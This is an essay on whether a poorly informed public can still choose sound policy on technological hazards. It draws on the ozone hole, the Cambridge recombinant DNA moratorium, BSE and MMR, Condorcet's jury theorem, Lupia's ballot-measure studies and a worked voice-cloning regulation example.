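In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFC makers called this speculative. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and the press called the thin patch a hole.

Most people never learned the chemistry of ozone depletion, but what they did learn about ozone was roughly right. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar assumed that scientific ignorance was widespread and asked why the ozone hole still produced some understanding and concern when climate change did not. Ungar argued that popular culture already had easy images for the ozone hole, such as a shield with a hole that lets in dangerous rays. The danger also felt immediate,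 since anyone could get skin cancer.

The confusion came when people tried to connect ozone with the climate. Many concluded that the hole lets in more sunlight and so heats the planet. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes this version and also its reverse, in which climate change makes the hole. (There is a real link, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, but it doesn't run through the hole.)

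News coverage never made this claim, according to Open University course material on a study of British media. About 55% of stories on climate change mentioned causes and four in ten newspaper articles mentioned greenhouse gases, but reporters rarely explained how the greenhouse effect works. Readers seem to have filled the gap with the other atmospheric problem they had heard of, a mistake that checking the articles for accuracy would not have caught.

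Policy went well despite this. Many Americans gave up CFC spray cans before their government banned most of them in 1978. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, while scientists were still making the measurements that settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Later amendments ended almost all production. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

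The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. This estimate is relative to a world that never controlled CFCs. Some countries had already acted, and others might have followed without a treaty, so the figure probably overstates what the treaty alone achieved.

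A better-informed public would probably have got much the same treaty. The belief that the ozone hole warms the planet is wrong, but it gives nobody a reason to keep CFCs. Voters needed to grasp only that a gas in spray cans was damaging something that protected them, and they did. Industry mattered too, because a handful of companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits in 1986 and could sell substitutes. The mistake may have done more harm later in the climate debate, because someone who thinks the ozone hole causes global warming may believe the world has already fixed the problem.

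### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some of the first researchers to do this worried that a harmless bacterium might pick up dangerous genes, and in 1974 they asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for such work in Cambridge, the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that the scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster.

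The city council held two hearings before overflow audiences in the summer of 1976. At the second, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered experiments that national guidelines assigned to P3 and P4 laboratories, the two highest of four containment levels. The council also voted for a board to study the question.

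The city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members and explained his choice in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute, and it would be hard to find undecided experts. He instead chose eight residents, including a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a nurse, a former mayor who ran a business and two doctors, one of whom specialised in infectious diseases. They could hire consultants, see the plans for the laboratories and question the universities' own safety committees.

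In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the national guidelines with additional precautions, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* in the Harvard student newspaper. The main precaution was for P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory, an idea the board took from a University of Michigan study. George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, was also impressed, and his only reservation was that the rules would have been strict enough for a P4 laboratory. Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by 90 days, but it was extended by 30.

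The city then went further than the national guidelines. It required safety training for workers and a representative of laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees, according to the National Library of Medicine.

The moratorium disrupted little research. It lasted about seven months and did not delay Harvard, whose P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June, though some at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already waiting. The precautions probably prevented little harm, since nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this kind of research. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported that the National Institutes of Health was already considering looser guidelines by December 1977, and the agency relaxed them over the following years. So the board was somewhat too careful by later standards. The rules don't seem to have deterred researchers,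 since Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

Of the six disputes, this is the one where learning most plausibly changed the decision. The council split 5–4 when it knew little, and six months later a board of ordinary residents had produced a plan that a leading opponent and a leading supporter both respected. But learning was not the only factor. Sullivan handpicked the members, and a council that had voted for a pause "in good faith" may have been looking for a way to lift it. The board also had time, a narrow question and technical staff to consult, which few voters get.

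### Limits of the comparison

These disputes are a poor sample because they are famous. People write books and hold inquiries when a scare or a reassurance ends badly, but they seldom investigate when a false belief about a hazard has no consequences. Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate recombinant DNA research, but those attempts are rarely cited. A fairer test would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the hazard stories that Singer and Endreny collected over four months of 1984, and follow each hazard to see what governments did and whether the early claims proved correct. Without such a test, we can't tell what share of mistaken beliefs lead to bad policy, or whether false alarms do more harm than false reassurance.

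These figures also differ in kind. Officials counted the dead cattle and the victims of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, but the 1,100 deaths a year in Germany, the 1.4 million life-years in India and the 443 million skin cancers are differences between the real world and a modelled one, and can depend on a single assumption. For example, if Golden Rice would not have been ready for Indian farmers until 2012, opposition to it caused almost none of the lost life-years.

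Officials and experts were sometimes the source of the error. A leading medical journal published the paper behind the MMR scare, and ministers and their advisers vouched for British beef. Advice to trust the authorities would have protected people when the vaccine was questioned in 1998, but it would have misled them about beef in 1990. Parents had no simple way to tell which assurance was reliable, since the government expressed great confidence both times.

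The British cases may also have influenced each other. Ministers admitted the danger of BSE in beef in March 1996, and less than two years later the British government was asking parents to believe that a vaccine was safe. Focus groups across Europe cited BSE as a reason for doubting regulators on GM crops. If the false reassurance about beef made people slower to believe true ones, then BSE caused part of the harm from the vaccine scare and the GM dispute, and treating the three as separate failures of public knowledge overlooks where the distrust came from.

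## Can a poorly informed public still choose sound policy?

A poorly informed public can still choose sound policy if people's mistakes cancel out, if they follow advice from someone who knows more and shares their goals, or if their mistakes are too small to change which policy seems best. These conditions are less likely to hold when one false figure has spread widely, because no opposite mistake offsets it and the people giving advice may believe it too. A false claim can also do harm without changing policy.

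### Do mistakes cancel out?

Suppose 100 people vote on two safeguards, one better than the other. Ten of them know which is better and vote for it. The other 90 guess, and about half of them happen to pick it, so it wins by 55 votes to 45. The ten informed voters have in effect settled the result. (With only 100 voters, luck would still deny the better safeguard a majority about one time in six. With a million voters in the same proportions, that would practically never happen.)

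Suppose 60% of the 90 uninformed voters choose the worse safeguard because they have read the same misleading story. The better one gets 36 votes from the other uninformed voters and 10 from the informed voters, so it loses by 46 to 54. It needs 40 of the 90 to reach 50 votes, so it loses if more than about 56% of uninformed voters choose the worse one. If *k* is the informed share of the electorate, this threshold is 1/(2(1 − *k*)). It is 71% when 30% of voters are informed, but only 50.5% when 1% are.

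Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, argue that public opinion deserves more trust than the ignorance of individual voters suggests. In the American surveys they collected, from 1935 to the late 1980s, opinion never moved by as much as six percentage points on 58% of the 1,128 policy questions asked more than once. When opinion did move, it usually responded sensibly to events. For example, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme during recessions. Page and Shapiro think individuals' wavering answers offset one another, which keeps overall opinion fairly steady.

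Steady opinion can still be wrong, because a mistake that everyone shares can be just as steady. Page and Shapiro accept this. They think the public responds sensibly to what it hears, but that officials and the media sometimes mislead it, and that a government deserves no credit for following manipulated opinions.

The French mathematician Condorcet made a similar case for majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as more people vote. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority of 10,001 is wrong about 98% of the time.

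The theorem's weak point is the assumption that voters' mistakes are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they still share evidence and ways of thinking, so one voter's error makes other voters' errors more likely. Suppose the evidence is sound on nine questions out of ten, where each voter is right 60% of the time, and misleading on the tenth, where each is right 40% of the time. The average voter is then right 58% of the time, and the majority in a huge electorate 90%. Going above 90% would require better evidence, however many people voted.

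The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, thinks that people often make the same mistakes. He accepts that errors sometimes cancel out, as when 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was a pound off, but those people could see the ox. On economic policy, he argues, people err in the same direction, and in *Majorities Against Utility* (2008) he writes that voters' errors "compound rather than cancel". Most overestimate the benefits of tariffs, for example, so candidates compete by offering higher tariffs than voters would want if they understood the effects.

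Caplan's main evidence is a survey that put the same questions about the economy to 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists. The two groups disagreed in predictable ways. Economists' privileged circumstances, such as higher incomes and safer jobs, explained less than 20% of the gap, and their politics explained none of it. The survey is evidence that the public shares the same errors only if the economists are right. They probably are about tariffs, but AI researchers have no similar consensus on questions such as the chance of a catastrophe, so a pollster couldn't use their forecasts to judge the public's. However, many Americans do seem to share the same mistaken belief about how chatbots work, a question that has a right answer.

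Even when guesses cancel out, the result may not be fair. In the example, ten informed voters decided for everyone, and if they were richer or older than the rest, the "better" safeguard might be the one that suited them. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Scott Althaus points out that political knowledge is scarce and uneven. In 1992, nearly nine in ten Americans could identify the vice president, but only a quarter could identify the Speaker of the House.

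In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) used surveys from 1988 and 1992 to simulate what Americans would think if they all knew a lot about politics. He estimated how opinions varied with knowledge among people of similar backgrounds, then calculated how each person would have answered if they were well informed. Compared with this simulated public, the real one was more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. The simulation assumes that people who learned more would come to think like well-informed people of similar backgrounds. But well-informed people may differ in other ways, such as how much they care about politics. Experiments that correct false beliefs seldom change policy views much, so the simulation probably overstates how much learning would change opinions.

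### Following someone who knows more

Voters can make up for ignorance by finding out who is behind a proposal. In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival measures on car insurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*, two came from the insurance industry, trial lawyers backed one, and a dissident insurer sponsored another. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported the fifth, Proposition 103. The industry spent $60 million, then a record for a campaign in the state.

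In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Los Angeles voters as they left the polls. He asked how they had voted on each ballot measure and tested whether they knew what it would do and where the insurance industry stood on it. Badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters, differing by at most about two percentage points on any measure. Badly informed voters who didn't know it differed from well-informed voters by 8 to 49 points, with the largest gap on Nader's measure.

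The match is weaker than it looks because Lupia's scoring treated some blank answers as correct, so people who guessed could be classed as well informed. If we count only the boxes people ticked, the gap is 3 to 8 points for voters who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who didn't. The pattern is still clear, but voters had learned the industry's position on their own, so those who knew it may have resembled well-informed voters in other ways.

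Following advice can make up for a voter's lack of information, but only under certain conditions. Lupia's slides *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) define a voter as competent if she would make the same choice with more information. In the model, advice persuades her only if she thinks the adviser probably wants the same outcome she wants and may know something she doesn't. If she is wrong about either, she can confidently follow bad advice. Penalties for lying, or a good chance that someone will check the claim, can make advice reliable even when she doubts the adviser.

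Lupia and Mathew McCubbins also ran a telephone experiment with 1,464 people. Some heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. The host's influence depended on whether listeners thought he knew the subject and usually agreed with them. Sharing the host's ideology mattered because it led people to expect agreement.

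Campaigners can exploit these conditions. Lupia noted that in 1988 the insurers channelled money through groups that appeared to speak for consumers, so a voter who trusted the name on a leaflet could end up voting the way the industry wanted. Lupia had already shown in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991) that voters without credible advice can vote for the outcome they like least, which lets wealthy groups manipulate results. Proposition 103 did pass, with 51.17% of the vote, but it carried only eight of California's 58 counties (*The State*, Los Angeles Times, 1988), including the one where Lupia's sample was drawn.

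A study of a later ballot measure was less encouraging. In 2008, Proposition 7 would have required Californian utilities to generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025, and the utilities funded a campaign of nearly $30 million against it. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 voters outside polling stations in San Diego. They first asked whether people favoured much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, and later how they had voted. Overall, 26.4% had voted against their stated preference, as had 35.7% of those who supported renewable energy. Neither knowing that the utilities opposed the measure nor knowing basic facts about it helped people to vote in line with their preferences.

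Some of those "mistakes" were probably reasonable. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that a supporter of renewable energy could have thought Proposition 7 was badly designed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, also opposed it. Others may have voted no because they weren't sure what the measure would do. A voter who learns that the utilities oppose a measure still has to work out whether they are protecting their profits or have spotted a real problem.

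Shortcuts are harder to use for AI than they were for car insurance in 1988, because AI companies disagree about regulation. "The industry is against it" is often untrue, so a voter would need to know which companies are on which side and why. Trusted advisers can also be mistaken. If an environmental group believes a false figure for AI's water use, everyone who relies on the group makes the same mistake, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

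### Wrong in size but right in direction

People who defend an exaggerated claim often say it was right in direction, as some did with the "five cars" comparison. This defence is weak on its own, because most technologies do some harm, so almost any claim of harm is right in direction. Legislators have to decide whether the harm is large enough to justify a particular safeguard.

A better test is whether correcting the error would change which policy ranks first. Suppose criminals who use AI to imitate people's voices cost a country's public $60 million a year. Legislators could make voice-cloning companies check their customers' identities, which would cost $10 million a year and prevent half the harm. Or they could ban voice cloning, which would prevent 90% of the harm but cost $100 million a year in lost uses, such as giving a voice to people who can no longer speak. Each option's net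 benefit is the harm it prevents minus its cost.

| Yearly harm that legislators believe in | Net benefit of identity checks | Net benefit of a ban | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million (a quarter of the truth) | −$2.5 million | −$86.5 million | Doing nothing |
| $60 million (true) | $20 million | −$46 million | Identity checks |
| $180 million (threefold exaggeration) | $80 million | $62 million | Identity checks |
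| $6,000 million (hundredfold exaggeration) | $2,990 million | $5,300 million | A ban |

The threefold exaggeration makes a ban look worthwhile, but identity checks still look better, so legislators make the right choice. After the hundredfold exaggeration they choose the ban, and the country loses $46 million a year instead of gaining $20 million. False reassurance can also lead legislators to the wrong choice. If the companies persuade them that the harm is only $15 million, doing nothing looks best.

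The ranking changes when the believed harm passes $225 million, which is 3.75 times the true figure. If the true harm were $200 million, a 13% exaggeration would change the ranking. The closer the options are, the smaller the error needed to change the decision, so even a large error can be harmless when one option is far ahead. The public's confusion about ozone and climate was harmless in this sense.

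The test is easier to apply to an invented country than to a real one. If honest estimates of the harm ranged from $100 million to $400 million, nobody could say which safeguard ranked first, and a campaigner who named one figure would be wrong mainly in sounding certain. People also value things differently. Someone who thinks a person's voice belongs to them alone may prefer a ban at any of these figures, in which case none of the errors affects their choice.

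The test can also miss how exaggeration affects priorities. Suppose the legislature has time for only one AI bill this year, and a different problem costs the public $100 million. Exaggerating the losses from voice scams threefold doesn't change which safeguard is best against them, but it moves them ahead of the larger problem.

### Harm that doesn't show up in policy

An exposed error makes people less likely to believe the speaker's next claim, which may be true and more important. Suppose a legislator thinks a campaigner is equally likely to be careful, with 5% of claims wrong, or careless, with 40% wrong. The legislator gives the campaigner's first claim a 78% chance of being right. If it turns out to be false, the probability that the campaigner is careful falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance that the next claim is right falls to 64%.

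Campaigners do lose trust when they make inaccurate claims, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. Newspapers rarely correct their errors, so most people never hear that a claim was wrong. Supporters often forgive, as Donald Trump's did after fact-checks in 2016. The loss of trust is probably greatest among opponents and undecided people, including the legislators whom a campaigner most needs to persuade. Opponents can also use one exposed error to cast doubt on everything else the campaigner says. Each real exaggeration about data centres makes it easier to believe the Rainey Center's message that people have spread lies about them. Officials and companies can lose trust in the same way, as the BSE affair suggests.

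A false belief can also produce a safeguard aimed at the wrong harm, even if the public was right to want one. A town that believes an inflated figure for water use might require a data centre to use dry cooling, then find that the extra electricity strains its grid. A poll on support for regulation would give the same result whichever harm the safeguard addressed, so a researcher who relied on it alone would conclude that the false belief had made no difference.

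The remaining objection is moral and doesn't depend on consequences. A doctor who lies to get a patient to take the right medicine may improve the patient's health, but the doctor has made a decision that belonged to the patient. A campaigner who wins a vote with a figure they know is false does something similar to the voters. Someone who thinks only results matter will reject this argument, and someone who accepts it might still excuse a lie in an emergency. But voters often have to live with a law for years, and if they supported it for a false reason, they can't judge whether it is working or when to repeal it. A campaigner who makes an honest mistake doesn't show voters the same disrespect unless they refuse to correct it.

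### Who gets to speak

Demands for accuracy can also shut people out. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher, wanted to give extra votes to people in occupations that required a good education. Many American states later used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Nobody in the AI debate is proposing anything like that, but a hearing where only people who can cite a study are taken seriously has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

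The sociologist Brian Wynne, who later worked on the focus groups about GM food, studied a case in which people without credentials knew something the experts didn't. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the government restricted the sale of sheep there. It expected to lift the restrictions within weeks, because caesium usually becomes locked in the soil. That is true of clay soils, but much of upland Cumbria is acidic peat, where plants kept absorbing caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

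Wynne interviewed the farmers and published the results in 1992. Officials had advised them to keep their sheep in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated, but the farmers knew there wasn't enough valley grass and they would need it later in the year. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, which would spoil the results. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

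Auditors who checked that debate against published science in 1986 would probably have wrongly accepted the officials' forecast and classed the farmers' objections as unverifiable. The same could happen to a resident who tells a council that the local wells run low every August, if the only official figures are annual averages. The council could check the claim by measuring the wells in August.

The farmers were experts on sheep and grass, not on radiation, and personal experience can also mislead. Many of the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their child's autism were right that the symptoms had appeared soon after the injection but wrong about the cause. So a council has good reason to record and check what residents have seen, and to be more careful with their explanations.

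People also use false statements to express objections that don't depend on them, as the Alhambra resident who saw "zero upside" in data centres may have done. A council that only corrects the statement misses the objection. Councils can fairly expect more precision from a developer, which has engineers and lawyers to check its figures, than from a resident with three minutes to speak.
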